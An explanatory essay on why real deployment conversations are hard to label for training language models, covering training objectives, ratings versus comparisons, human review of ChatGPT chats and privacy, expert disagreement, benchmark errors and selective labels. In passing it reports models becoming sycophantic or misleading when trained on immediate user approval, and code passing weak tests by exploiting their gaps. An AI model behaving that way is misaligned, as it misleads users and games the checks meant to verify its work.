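# Training AI models on deployment data that is hard to label

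## How labels tell a model what to do

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. This gives it fluency and a lot of knowledge but doesn't make it an assistant. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of researcher Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, gives the example of a pretrained model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more questions about capitals. A later stage, post-training, teaches the model to answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company first uses supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then reinforcement learning on a mix of reward signals.

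Both steps require labels. A label is information attached to an example that specifies what the output should be or how good it was. Developers have traditionally obtained labels by paying annotators to write, rate or compare answers. Every popular model also accumulates a record of real requests and answers, far more than annotators could review, and almost all of it is unlabeled. This record is attractive as training data, but it is hard to use because nobody has established whether most of the answers were any good.

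### A tenant's question

Suppose a tenant renting a flat from a private landlord in England pastes a clause from her lease into an AI assistant in June 2026. The clause lets the landlord raise the rent by 8% every year, and she asks whether it is enforceable.

A confident answer from the assistant might be "Yes, you signed the agreement, so the clause binds you and you have to pay." A hedged answer might be "Probably not. Since 1 May 2026, most private landlords can't use a clause like this for a new increase and have to follow a statutory procedure instead. This may not cover you if you are a lodger or a social tenant, so check what kind of tenancy you have."

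The hedged answer is correct. According to *The Renters' Rights Act Information Sheet 2026* (2026), which the UK government publishes for tenants, landlords can't use rent review clauses for new increases after that date. They must give at least two months' written notice on a set form, and they can raise the rent only once a year. The hedge is also correct because the new rules don't usually apply to lodgers or people in social housing.

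The request is ordinary. *On the Unexpected Use of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (Furth-Matzkin, 2017) examined 70 leases from Greater Boston. Of these, 51 (73%) contained at least one unenforceable clause, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Furth-Matzkin also surveyed 279 Massachusetts tenants. Over 90% had looked to their lease to work out their rights, and only a handful had asked a lawyer. *Leases as Forms* (Hoffman and Strezhnev, 2021) studied about 170,000 leases from Philadelphia eviction cases and found them highly likely to contain unenforceable terms. So a tenant who reads her lease carefully can come to believe something false about the law, and the confident answer would confirm it.

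The developer has a record of the exchange. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) represents such a record as $(x, y, o)$, where $x$ is the conversation up to and including the tenant's request, $y$ is the assistant's answer, and $o$ is the tenant's next message. If the assistant gave the confident answer and the tenant typed "thanks, that's clear", nothing in the record marks $y$ as wrong.

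### Two objectives, each with a blank

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given answers. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to request $x$, and $y^*$ for the answer that someone has supplied as the target. The loss, meaning the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative log-probability of the target:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t})$$

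Each term in the sum covers one token of the target, given the request and the tokens before it. Lambert notes in the RLHF Book that this is the same loss as in pretraining, except that developers mask out the request, so the model learns to write answers rather than to predict what users ask.

English tenancy law affects the update only through the target $y^*$. Suppose the model opens its reply to the tenant with "Yes" 70% of the time and "Probably" 10% of the time. If $y^*$ is the hedged answer, its first token adds $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$ to the loss, and the update makes "Probably" more likely. If $y^*$ is the confident answer, its first token adds $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$, and the update makes "Yes" even more likely.

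Reinforcement learning works on answers that the model itself writes during training. A number $R(x, y)$, the reward or score, stands for how good an answer is, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely so as to raise the average:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x, y)\right]$$

$D$ is the collection of requests. Nobody can average over every possible answer, so developers sample a batch, score it and use that. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of the same book, boils the update down to two factors, which for a whole answer come to:

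$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \left(R(x,y) - b\right)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes answer $y$ more likely. The bracket determines whether the parameters move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. The baseline $b$ can be the average score of the other answers to the same request.

Suppose the model writes one confident and one hedged answer to the tenant, and someone scores the confident one 0 and the hedged one 1. Each answer's baseline is the other one's score, so the brackets are 0 − 1 = −1 for the confident answer and 1 − 0 = +1 for the hedged one. The model becomes less likely to write the confident answer and more likely to write the hedged one. If the scores were swapped, the model would wrongly become more likely to write the confident answer. If both answers scored 4 out of 5, both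 brackets would be zero and the scores wouldn't change the model.

Supervised fine-tuning follows the same gradient, with a weight of 1 and the supplied answer in place of the model's own. The label supplies the answer $y^*$ in supervised fine-tuning and the score $R$ in reinforcement learning. Without it, neither the loss nor the average score can be computed.

A model can be trained to reproduce the recorded answers without labels, but this achieves little unless someone or something judges which answers are better. A model that trains on an unselected sample of what it already writes gets no push in any direction on average, because the gradient of the log-probability, averaged over a model's own answers, is exactly zero. Lambert uses this identity to show that subtracting a baseline does no harm. If a different model wrote the answers, training pushes the model toward that other model's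 habits, including its mistakes.

Reinforcement learning also needs a score for every new answer, and a run can go through thousands or millions of batches, which is more than annotators can score. Developers therefore often collect a limited number of judgements and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts a score for any answer and supplies $R$. The reward model may reduce the effect of occasional annotator mistakes, but if all the annotators missed the same problem, there is little reason to expect the reward model to detect it.

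### Correct answers, ratings, comparisons and outcomes

The most informative label is a correct answer. It can be a bare verdict ("unenforceable") or a demonstration, which is a full answer that a person writes for the model to imitate. A demonstration presents a text as a good reply without identifying which features make it good. For example, a single demonstration can't show whether the word "probably" matters more than the length. The person who wrote it may also have got the law wrong, so a demonstration becomes a checked label only after a reliable method, such as careful expert review or comparison with a known outcome, has confirmed that it is correct.

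A label that records only the verdict also leaves out other qualities of a good response. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, put 300 test questions about tenancies in New South Wales to a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had two legal experts assess the responses. With no safeguards, the model matched the reference verdict on 82.3% of questions, but 20.7% of its responses contained a serious failure, such as law from the wrong jurisdiction, an invented citation or unsupported certainty. Only 58.7% passed every test that applied to them, so at least 23.6% had the right verdict but failed another test. Safeguards such as checking each claim against its source, and letting the system ask for a missing fact or decline to answer, cut serious failures to 5.7%. The match with the reference verdicts rose only to 84.0%, so a developer who looked only at verdicts would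 have missed nearly all of the improvement. A stronger model would presumably do better on both measures, but verdict labels still wouldn't record these other failures.

A rating scores a single answer, perhaps from 1 to 5 or as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It records how good one person thought the answer was at the time. It doesn't include a better answer, and two people may rate the same answer differently. It also leaves out what the rater checked, which for the tenant is probably nothing. She asked because she didn't know, and she may prefer the confident answer because it is short and settles the matter. A thumbs-up is therefore harder to interpret than a thumbs-down. OpenAI has used both kinds of rating from ChatGPT as one of its reward signals, reasoning that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

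A comparison is a judgement that one of two answers to the same request is better. Annotators often mark it on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce this to a winner and a loser before they train a reward model to score winners above losers. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that comparisons are useful because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. He adds that the chosen answer is often better than the alternative without being correct in any absolute sense. If an annotator saw two confident answers to the tenant that were both wrong about the rent, one courteous and one curt, the courteous one would probably win.

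The fourth kind of information is a later outcome, meaning what happened after someone acted on the answer. For example, the tenant refuses the increase, and the landlord backs down or a tribunal rules. This outcome is much closer to what she cares about than her opinion of the chat is, and the two can differ greatly. In an experiment reported in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people shopped with the help of one of two chatbots. The researchers had trained one on immediate feedback from simulated users, and the other on feedback the simulated users gave after seeing the likely consequences of their choice. At the end of the conversation, participants rated the two almost identically, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Then those who had bought something learned whether the product met their requirements. The immediate-feedback chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the other's barely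 changed, at 3.71. The regret rate was 64% for the immediate-feedback chatbot and 23% for the other.

That is strong evidence against treating satisfaction as a stand-in for usefulness, at least when the chatbot knows the facts and the user doesn't, as in the tenant's case. But outcomes don't always show whether an answer was good either. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, and a tenant who believes the confident answer and pays the increase will likewise never find out whether it was right. Outcomes can also have other causes, since the landlord may drop the increase to keep a reliable tenant, regardless of the clause. They also come weeks after the conversation, usually where the developer can't see them.

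### When a program can do the checking

For some tasks, a program can compute $R$. A unit test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof. A game ends in a win or a loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these domains along with formal logic and factual questions that a database lookup can settle. Developers call training on such scores reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), an overview from a statistical perspective, writes the score as $v(x, y) \in \{0, 1\}$ and explains that it removes much of the noise of human judgement and that the hard part becomes finding any answer that earns a 1.

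A check covers only the properties it tests. Broken code can pass a weak set of tests by exploiting gaps in them, and correct code can still be unreadable. A machine-checked proof is about as good as labels get, but someone still has to make sure the formal statement is the one they meant to prove.

No such program exists for advice, analysis or long reports. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) describes the true objective for open-ended tasks as a hidden quality function $Q(x, y)$ that has no verifier. The paper proposes converting the task into a game around a fact that the environment picks, such as which player is the spy, so that a program can check the players' guesses. In the spy game, the score accurately measures how well players spot the spy, but only experiments can establish how far that skill carries over to good writing.

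*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model series from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, also distinguishes tasks that are easy to verify from those that are hard. Simple rules and test cases work well for the easy tasks, while the hard ones traditionally required extensive human annotation and a reward model. For the hard tasks, DeepSeek now has the model itself grade answers using written rubrics and only a small set of human annotations.

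For some clauses, a statute makes the lease question nearly checkable. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 15*, for example, voids any lease term that frees a landlord from liability for his own negligence. But someone still has to read the clause, find the law and match the two. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) contains 6,853 yes/no questions about housing law in US states, and a program can mark a model's answers instantly because legally trained researchers and students have already searched each jurisdiction's law by hand. The automatic check therefore relies on earlier human labelling and works only for the questions in the benchmark.

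### What makes production data different

Production data, or deployment data, consists of the requests, answers and user reactions that a developer records while a model is in real use. It differs from a prepared training set in who chose the requests, whether there is an answer key, and where the answers came from.

Nobody chooses the requests in deployment data, whereas even a prepared set meant to be realistic involves many choices. For *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) wanted legal questions like those people bring to chatbots, so they started from Reddit posts. They then selected 100 for variety, with 25 from each of four areas of law, rewrote each as a neutral scenario of one or two sentences plus a single question, and removed wording that gave away the location. Real users don't prepare their questions this way. A tenant may paste half a clause, forget to mention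 the country and ask about her deposit in the same message. These messy requests are also much of the appeal of deployment data. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that real use brings tasks and demands well beyond what any controlled training setting can anticipate.

Kleine Buening and colleagues note that user interactions come without explicit labels, demonstrations, comparisons or rewards. Often the user doesn't react to the answer at all. WildFeedback, one collection the researchers used, holds about 20,000 real conversations, and in around 6,000 of them the user made a single request, got a single answer and left. Those conversations don't show whether the answer was perfect or useless.

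A prepared set typically has answers that someone was willing to vouch for, whereas a log pairs each request with whatever a model produced. That model may not be the one the developer now wants to train. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in that collection, and Kleine Buening and colleagues used those answers to train models from the Qwen3 and Olmo3 families.

Researchers also see only part of real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The sample included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. It excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from the coding agent Codex, and everything sent through OpenAI's API. If the tenant had asked her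 question through a housing charity's chatbot that runs on the API, the sample would not include her record.

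## Why real deployment data is hard to label

Before a developer can use the tenant's exchange as a labelled example, someone has to find it among billions of others and have permission to read it. They then have to work out what the tenant wanted, know enough tenancy law to judge the answer, and choose a label that a second annotator would agree with. The developer may never learn what happened after she acted on the advice, which would be the best evidence of whether the advice was good.

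### Billions of messages

By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Superlines' industry guide *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* lists this as still the latest figure OpenAI has disclosed, but the real number is probably much higher by now. ChatGPT grew from about 700 million weekly users in July 2025 to more than 1 billion by August 2026, which would mean about 3.6 billion messages a day if use per person stayed constant. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* also found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

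Annotators are too slow to read more than a small fraction of ChatGPT messages. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a Guardian report on the thousands of contractors who rate Google's AI products. One of them described dozens of tasks a day, with 10 minutes for each. At that pace, a reviewer would finish 48 tasks in eight hours without a break. If 500 reviewers each read one ChatGPT message per task, they would read 24,000 a day, or about one in 100,000. With 5,000 reviewers, it would be about one in 10,000. Reading every message would take 52 million reviewers and, at $50 an hour, cost about $21 billion a day. If each task covered a whole conversation, reviewers would read only a few times as many messages.

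Reviewing a tiny share of the answers can be enough to measure how good they are overall. If 10% of answers were bad, an estimate from a random sample of 24,000 would usually be within about 0.4 percentage points of the true rate. But a sample that size would include very few examples of any rare request. Suppose one message in a million is about a rent clause like the tenant's. ChatGPT would receive 2,500 of these a day, but the 500 reviewers would come across one about every six weeks and would need more than a year to see ten.

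### Project Lily and permission to read

Users' conversations are also private, and many users don't expect anyone to read them. In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. Cox had seen instruction guides, internal Slack channels, the rating system and some real prompts.

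A reviewer picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. The reviewer then summarises what the user seems to want ChatGPT to do, and rates and critiques a set of responses that ChatGPT has generated for the prompt. These can include responses that the user never saw.

Under one of the guides, an excellent response understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". In practice, accuracy seems to get much less attention than style. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which draws on the 404 Media material, reviewers look for problems such as "AI-speak", condescension, emojis and sycophancy, but don't grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. ChatGPT is allowed to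 write that it found some information, but not about what it likes to do "as a chef". Tech Times UK infers that separate teams check accuracy, which is plausible. If so, a Lily rating of the tenant's exchange would be useful for judging ChatGPT's tone, but nearly useless for judging whether it got English law right.

Reviewers earn more than 50 dollars an hour, which is high pay for work that one of them called "very rote". The same reviewer complained that the instructions keep changing and often contradict each other. Two reviewers following different versions could therefore rate the same response differently.

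The dashboard hides usernames, and OpenAI first runs the conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. OpenAI admits that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references, and that it can remove too much or too little when it has little context, especially in short texts. Cox found that reviewers sometimes see a "user memories summary" above the prompt, which describes what the person has used ChatGPT for before and, in some cases, where they may live. In some of the prompts Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation secret. Reviewers have to escalate tasks that contain personal information or raise safety concerns.

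As of December 2026, OpenAI allows authorised staff and outside service providers to access consumers' content, including prompts, responses, images and files, to improve its models unless the user has opted out. It doesn't use temporary chats for this purpose, but a temporary chat becomes an ordinary one if the user saves it. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces or from its API, although an organisation can choose to share data. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days unless it keeps them for legal or security reasons or has already de-identified them and detached them from the account, so users can't be sure that deleting a chat withdraws it from training.

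Other developers handle consent differently. The Next Web article *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses human review for users who switch the relevant setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini has a notice saying that humans review some saved chats. People who switch a setting on are likely to be quite different from people who never switch it off, so it matters for training which group a developer relies on.

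It is less clear whether OpenAI's default is lawful in Europe. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats. The company didn't answer before publication and afterwards pointed to a help page. Constantin argues that the EU Court of Justice settled the main question in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The court held that whoever collects personal data must inform people before passing it on, and that this duty depends on the collector's position, not the recipient's. On this reading, OpenAI must inform users even if a contractor can't identify who wrote a prompt. That seems right, but the ruling as Constantin describes it establishes when the duty applies, not whether a help page and a settings menu are enough to meet it. Italy's regulator had earlier fined OpenAI 15 million euros, 9 million of it for processing data without an adequate legal basis.

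Users in the US have also gone to court. Two users allege in a proposed class action that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations are, according to *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* from Law360, a legal news service. Another suit, covered in Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*, alleges that the company trained on sensitive data from children without valid consent. These are only allegations, and outsiders have little information to test them with. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) gives OpenAI zero both for disclosing its main sources of usage data for training and for disclosing how it notifies the users concerned.

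Consent also limits which records a developer can label. People may well opt out or use a temporary chat for the questions that matter most to them, such as a diagnosis or a dispute with a landlord. This is a guess, and a developer would find it hard to check without reading the chats it has agreed not to use.

### What the annotator doesn't know

Suppose the tenant hasn't opted out and a reviewer receives her exchange. He sees a clause and a question, but not the rest of the lease. He may not know whether she lives in England, whether she is a lodger, or whether she wants to fight the increase or just budget for it. He has to guess some of this in the second step of a Lily task, which is to summarise what the user seems to want.

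We can write the missing facts as $c$, for context. Whether an answer is good depends on all three of request, answer and context, so the true score is $R(x, y, c)$. The annotator sees only $x$ and $y$. Even a perfect annotator can then do no better than an average over the contexts that might lie behind the request:

$$\bar R(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[R(x, y, c) \mid x\right]$$

Suppose the new rules cover 90% of the people who paste a clause like this, and the other 10% are lodgers or social tenants. A flat "No, your landlord can't use this clause" is right for that 90%, so its average score is 0.9. But an annotator who pictures a typical private tenant will probably mark it correct. Training on that label makes the flat answer more likely for everyone who sends a similar message, including those the rules don't cover. The hedged answer is right in every case because it states the condition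 that the annotator can't check.

An annotator who lacks context can still label answers by favouring those that state their assumptions or ask for the missing fact. This works less well when the relevant context is large. For example, whether an assistant's bug fix works may depend on hundreds of files, and an answer can't state its assumptions about all of them.

Privacy protection makes the problem worse. If a filter removes the name of the tenant's town, it may remove the only clue that she lives in England and not in Scotland, where different rules apply. OpenAI says it shares the minimum amount of content its service providers need, which is a sensible privacy rule, but it is hard to know in advance what an annotator will need. The memory summaries in Project Lily seem to give the reviewer more context but the user less privacy.

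In physics, a missing assumption can change the correct answer by a precise amount. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of six physics benchmarks (sets of test questions with reference answers) by faculty members and graduate researchers. One question asked for the lowest energy of a model of a magnet to three decimal places, but didn't specify whether the interaction strength multiplied one standard kind of mathematical operator or another kind half its size. Each interaction multiplies two of these operators, so the two readings give energies that differ by a factor of four. Another of the benchmarks had 50 questions, written by expert researchers, about the theory of solids and other condensed matter. The auditors kept 49 but had to repair the wording or reference answer of 29.

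Specialists wrote these questions and wanted each to have exactly one answer. The tenant only wanted to know about her rent, so her message is likely to leave out much more.

### When the expert is wrong

An annotator who has all the context still needs to know the subject. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) illustrates how much expert time this can take. It contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer that a program can compare with a reference. Without AI, a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less to solve, and experts in neighbouring specialties considerably longer.

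One of the 50 problems concerns black holes in four-dimensional spacetime. One of the researchers had co-written a paper on the five-dimensional version, and adapting his own calculation took him about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before the current generation of AI agents, only a few other experts could have solved the problem, and that they would have needed several days. The researchers also doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50. A developer would need to hire many different specialists to label answers across the whole set.

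A new question from a user comes without a reference answer, so someone has to produce one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of under 3 dollars per problem. A label that takes an expert a day would cost 400 dollars even at the 50 dollars an hour that Lily pays, which is over a hundred times as much as the model's answer.

Experts also make mistakes when they write questions and reference answers. After Chandra and colleagues finished their final runs, an automated analysis of the answers revealed two prompts that hadn't fully specified which conventions to use. Their grading key allows for the choices the models made, and they warn that other ambiguities may have gone undetected. In ordinary labelling, people don't normally go back to look for such faults, so a correct answer could stay in the data marked as a mistake.

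Ansari and colleagues' audit of six benchmarks shows how common this is. For four of the benchmarks, they took the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, had failed on every attempt according to the original grading. They gave each question to a physicist in the relevant subfield, who first checked whether the question made sense and the reference answer was correct. If either was faulty, the case counted as a benchmark error. Otherwise, the physicist decided whether the model or the grader had made the mistake. The procedure was somewhat different for the other two benchmarks, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, and the split between grader errors and benchmark errors isn't available for them.

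| Benchmark | Fault in question or reference answer | Fault in grading | Model actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| All | 194 | 95 | 19 |

The model had actually made a mistake in only 19 of 308 cases, or 6%. Some of the grading faults were very simple. In one PHYBench question about the tension in a rope, the model answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ and the reference answer was $\sqrt{6}P/18$. These are the same number, but the automatic grader compares how expressions are written, so it gave the model zero.

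HLE-Physics, the physics part of the test Humanity's Last Exam, is the most worrying case for anyone who hopes to buy good labels from experts. Domain experts wrote its questions, but the auditors threw out 86 of 202 (43%). Ansari and colleagues also cite an earlier audit in which the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong.

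The auditors mostly looked at cases in which the model and the reference disagreed, so the 63% of cases with a benchmark error isn't the share of all reference answers that are bad. The true share of bad questions in HLE-Physics could still be higher than 43%, because nobody examined questions on which the model had reproduced a wrong reference answer. The auditors could also see the model's response, and a fluent wrong derivation may have persuaded some of them. This is unlikely to explain most of the 194 cases, since many involve plain defects, such as a missing convention, that anyone in the field can confirm.

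Training on a wrong answer key damages the model. Suppose a model writes four answers to a question whose reference answer is wrong. Three are correct and score 0, and one makes the same mistake as the reference and scores 1. If each answer's weight in the update is its score minus the average score of the other three, the wrong answer gets 1 − 0 = +1 and each correct answer gets 0 − ⅓ = −⅓. The update makes the mistake more likely and the correct answers less likely. If all four answers are correct, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing. The damage is therefore greatest on questions where the model is usually right but sometimes makes the reference's mistake.

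The tenant's question is much easier than research physics, and any housing lawyer could probably label it in a few minutes. But a lawyer who didn't know about the rules that took effect on 1 May 2026 might confidently give it the wrong label.

### How often experts agree

The obvious remedy for an annotator's mistakes is to ask a second annotator. This also makes some errors easy to detect, since two annotators who contradict each other about a fact can't both be right.

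In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians graded five language models' answers to clinical questions. Pairs of physicians agreed on whether an answer was correct between 80.1% and 89.1% of the time on average, depending on which model wrote it.

That sounds good, but some agreement happens by chance. Two of the models were so weak that the physicians' final verdict was "correct" for only 13.6% and 16.6% of their answers, and anyone who marked nearly everything wrong would have agreed with the physicians most of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

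$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two physicians each mark 15% of answers correct. By chance they would agree on $0.15^2 + 0.85^2 = 74.5\%$ of answers. If they agree on 89%, kappa is only $(0.89 - 0.745)/(1 - 0.745) \approx 0.57$. The physicians in the German study had kappas between 0.555 and 0.656, with a mean of 0.612, which is moderate to substantial agreement by the usual standards.

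We can also roughly estimate how often each physician was wrong. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, each physician is right with probability $q$, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Agreement rates of 80% and 89% then imply that about 11% and 6% of individual labels, respectively, would be wrong. If physicians tend to make the same mistakes, the real error rate is higher, and we can't tell from agreement rates how much higher.

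If each physician is right 89% of the time, a majority vote of three is right about 97% of the time, again assuming their mistakes are unrelated. But voting takes three times as many reviews, so the 500 reviewers who could read one message in 100,000 would now read one in 300,000. Voting also doesn't correct mistakes that reviewers share, such as when three lawyers all remember last year's rules instead of the current ones.

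The same physicians agreed far less about how difficult the questions were. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that also works for scores on a scale, was 0.208 for difficulty, compared with a mean of 0.598 for correctness. This isn't surprising, because a question that a cardiologist finds easy may be hard for a dermatologist, and neither is necessarily making an error.

Why annotators disagree matters a lot for training. Suppose two annotators score the hedged answer to the tenant 5 and 1 out of 5. Perhaps one finds "Probably not" careful and the other finds it evasive. That is a difference of taste, and the average of 3 is a reasonable description of a divided audience. But perhaps the annotator who gave it 1 thinks the clause is still enforceable. Then the disagreement is about a fact, and the average of 3 is halfway between a right label and a wrong one. The developer sees the same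 two scores in both cases. More annotators would help measure taste more precisely, but to resolve the factual dispute, someone needs to look up the law.

A developer can separate the two by asking narrower questions. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical questions, physicians judged each answer against up to 30 yes-or-no criteria. Two groups did this independently, one of 90 physicians, most of them still in training, and one of 45 more senior physicians. With a checklist, an annotator's dislike of the tone can't easily lower the mark for the dosage. But checklists take a lot of work, since 11 models answering 250 cases produce 2,750 answers, which require up to 82,500 decisions from each group. Someone also has to write the criteria, and a mistake in one affects every annotator who applies it. The analysis compared the groups, not individual physicians, so it can't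 show how much individual doctors disagreed.

### Outcomes come late, or not at all

If annotators are expensive and fallible, a developer might prefer to wait for the actual outcome, but that can take a long time. The landlord's notice alone takes two months or more, and a tribunal dispute adds to that. The model that gave the advice may be out of use by then.

The record of the chat may also be gone. If the tenant deletes the chat, OpenAI normally removes it within 30 days, well before the notice period ends. OpenAI may keep a copy that it has already de-identified and detached from her account. This protects her privacy, but the developer can no longer match the advice with what she later reports, which makes it harder to learn whether the assistant helped her.

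An outcome can also be out of date by the time a developer trains on it. Suppose another tenant asked about a similar clause in February 2026, the assistant told him to pay, and he lost his challenge to an increase that took effect in April. The label from that outcome is correct for that increase, but a model trained on it in June would learn a rule that ended on 1 May.

The model's answer also influences whether there will be an outcome to observe. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases receive a label. In the standard example, a bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan, so it never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid.

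Suppose 1,000 private tenants in England ask about a clause like the one in our example in June 2026, and the new rules protect all of them. The assistant confidently tells 800 of them that they have to pay, and tells the other 200 that they probably don't. Of the first 800, 760 pay and 40 challenge the increase anyway and win. Of the other 200, 50 pay and 150 challenge it and win. The developer hears about every challenge but never from a tenant who pays.

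There are now 190 cases with a known outcome and 810 without. If the developer treats silence as a sign that the answer was right, the confident answer seems to have been right for 760 of 800 tenants, or 95%. It was wrong for all 800, but it discouraged the challenges that would have revealed this.

The developer could instead ignore the silent cases. In this example, that leads to the right verdict on the confident answer, but only because the clause is unenforceable for everyone. The verdict would also be based on just the 40 people who were stubborn or well advised enough to disregard the answer. In a more realistic group that included lodgers, the tenants who went ahead with a challenge would tend to be those with a strong case, so their results would be a poor guide to everyone else's.

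Even a perfectly observed outcome covers only the answer that the assistant gave. If a tenant read the confident answer and paid, nobody knows what she would have done after reading the hedged one. Training requires information about which of several possible answers is better. In the reinforcement learning update, for example, the baseline can be the score of another answer to the same request, and an outcome never provides that second score. An annotator, by contrast, can compare the two answers directly.

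Comparing tenants who got different answers doesn't fully solve this. The assistant may have given the hedged answer mostly to people who mentioned an unusual living arrangement, so the two groups might have fared differently whatever it told them. A developer could also train a reward model to predict the missing outcomes, but it would have to learn from the answers the old model gave. If the old model never gave the hedged answer, the reward model would have no examples of how that answer turned out.

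Ideally, the developer would choose at random which tenants get which answer. The two groups would then be alike on average, so if one group ended up paying less, the developer could attribute that to the advice. But it would still have to find out what the silent tenants paid, and it would have to give half of all the tenants advice that it suspects is wrong.

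## How comparisons replace written answers

A comparison provides a judgement on two answers to the same request, which an outcome can't provide. The annotator also doesn't have to write an answer. To get a demonstration for the tenant's question, a developer needs someone who can write a good legal answer, but for a comparison the developer can let the model write both answers and ask someone to pick one.

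### When judging is easier than writing

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person would find it very hard to demonstrate a backflip by controlling the robot's joints, and it is unclear how to write a formula that scores a good one. But almost anyone can watch two short clips and choose the one that looks more like a backflip. After 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again.

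The researchers also tested the method on tasks with a known score, which they hid from the learning system. Contractors saw pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and took three to five seconds to respond. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score. On seven Atari games, the system learned a lot from 5,500 comparisons in most games, but it often did worse than training on the true score.

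Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips instead of giving them numerical scores because the comparisons were more consistent. This is plausible, since a person comparing two clips has both in front of them and doesn't have to remember what they gave a 4 out of 5 an hour ago.

Comparisons save less work when the important difference is hard to see. In the Atari game Qbert, the system never learned to beat the first level from human comparisons, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. The tenant's question is also hard to judge. An annotator who doesn't know the current rules has to look them up before he can choose between "Yes, you have to pay" and "Probably not". After that, writing the answer himself would take only a few more minutes.

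Judging also becomes harder as the two answers become more alike. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. The best annotators agreed with the researchers about 85% of the time on the easiest pairs. The weakest agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same trained model. Agreement among the researchers rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from one person noticing something another had missed, although people who discuss a choice may also just give in.

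### From choices to scores

In the standard method, the developer samples two of a model's answers to a request, asks an annotator to choose between them, trains a reward model on many such choices, and uses reinforcement learning to make answers with a high predicted reward more likely.

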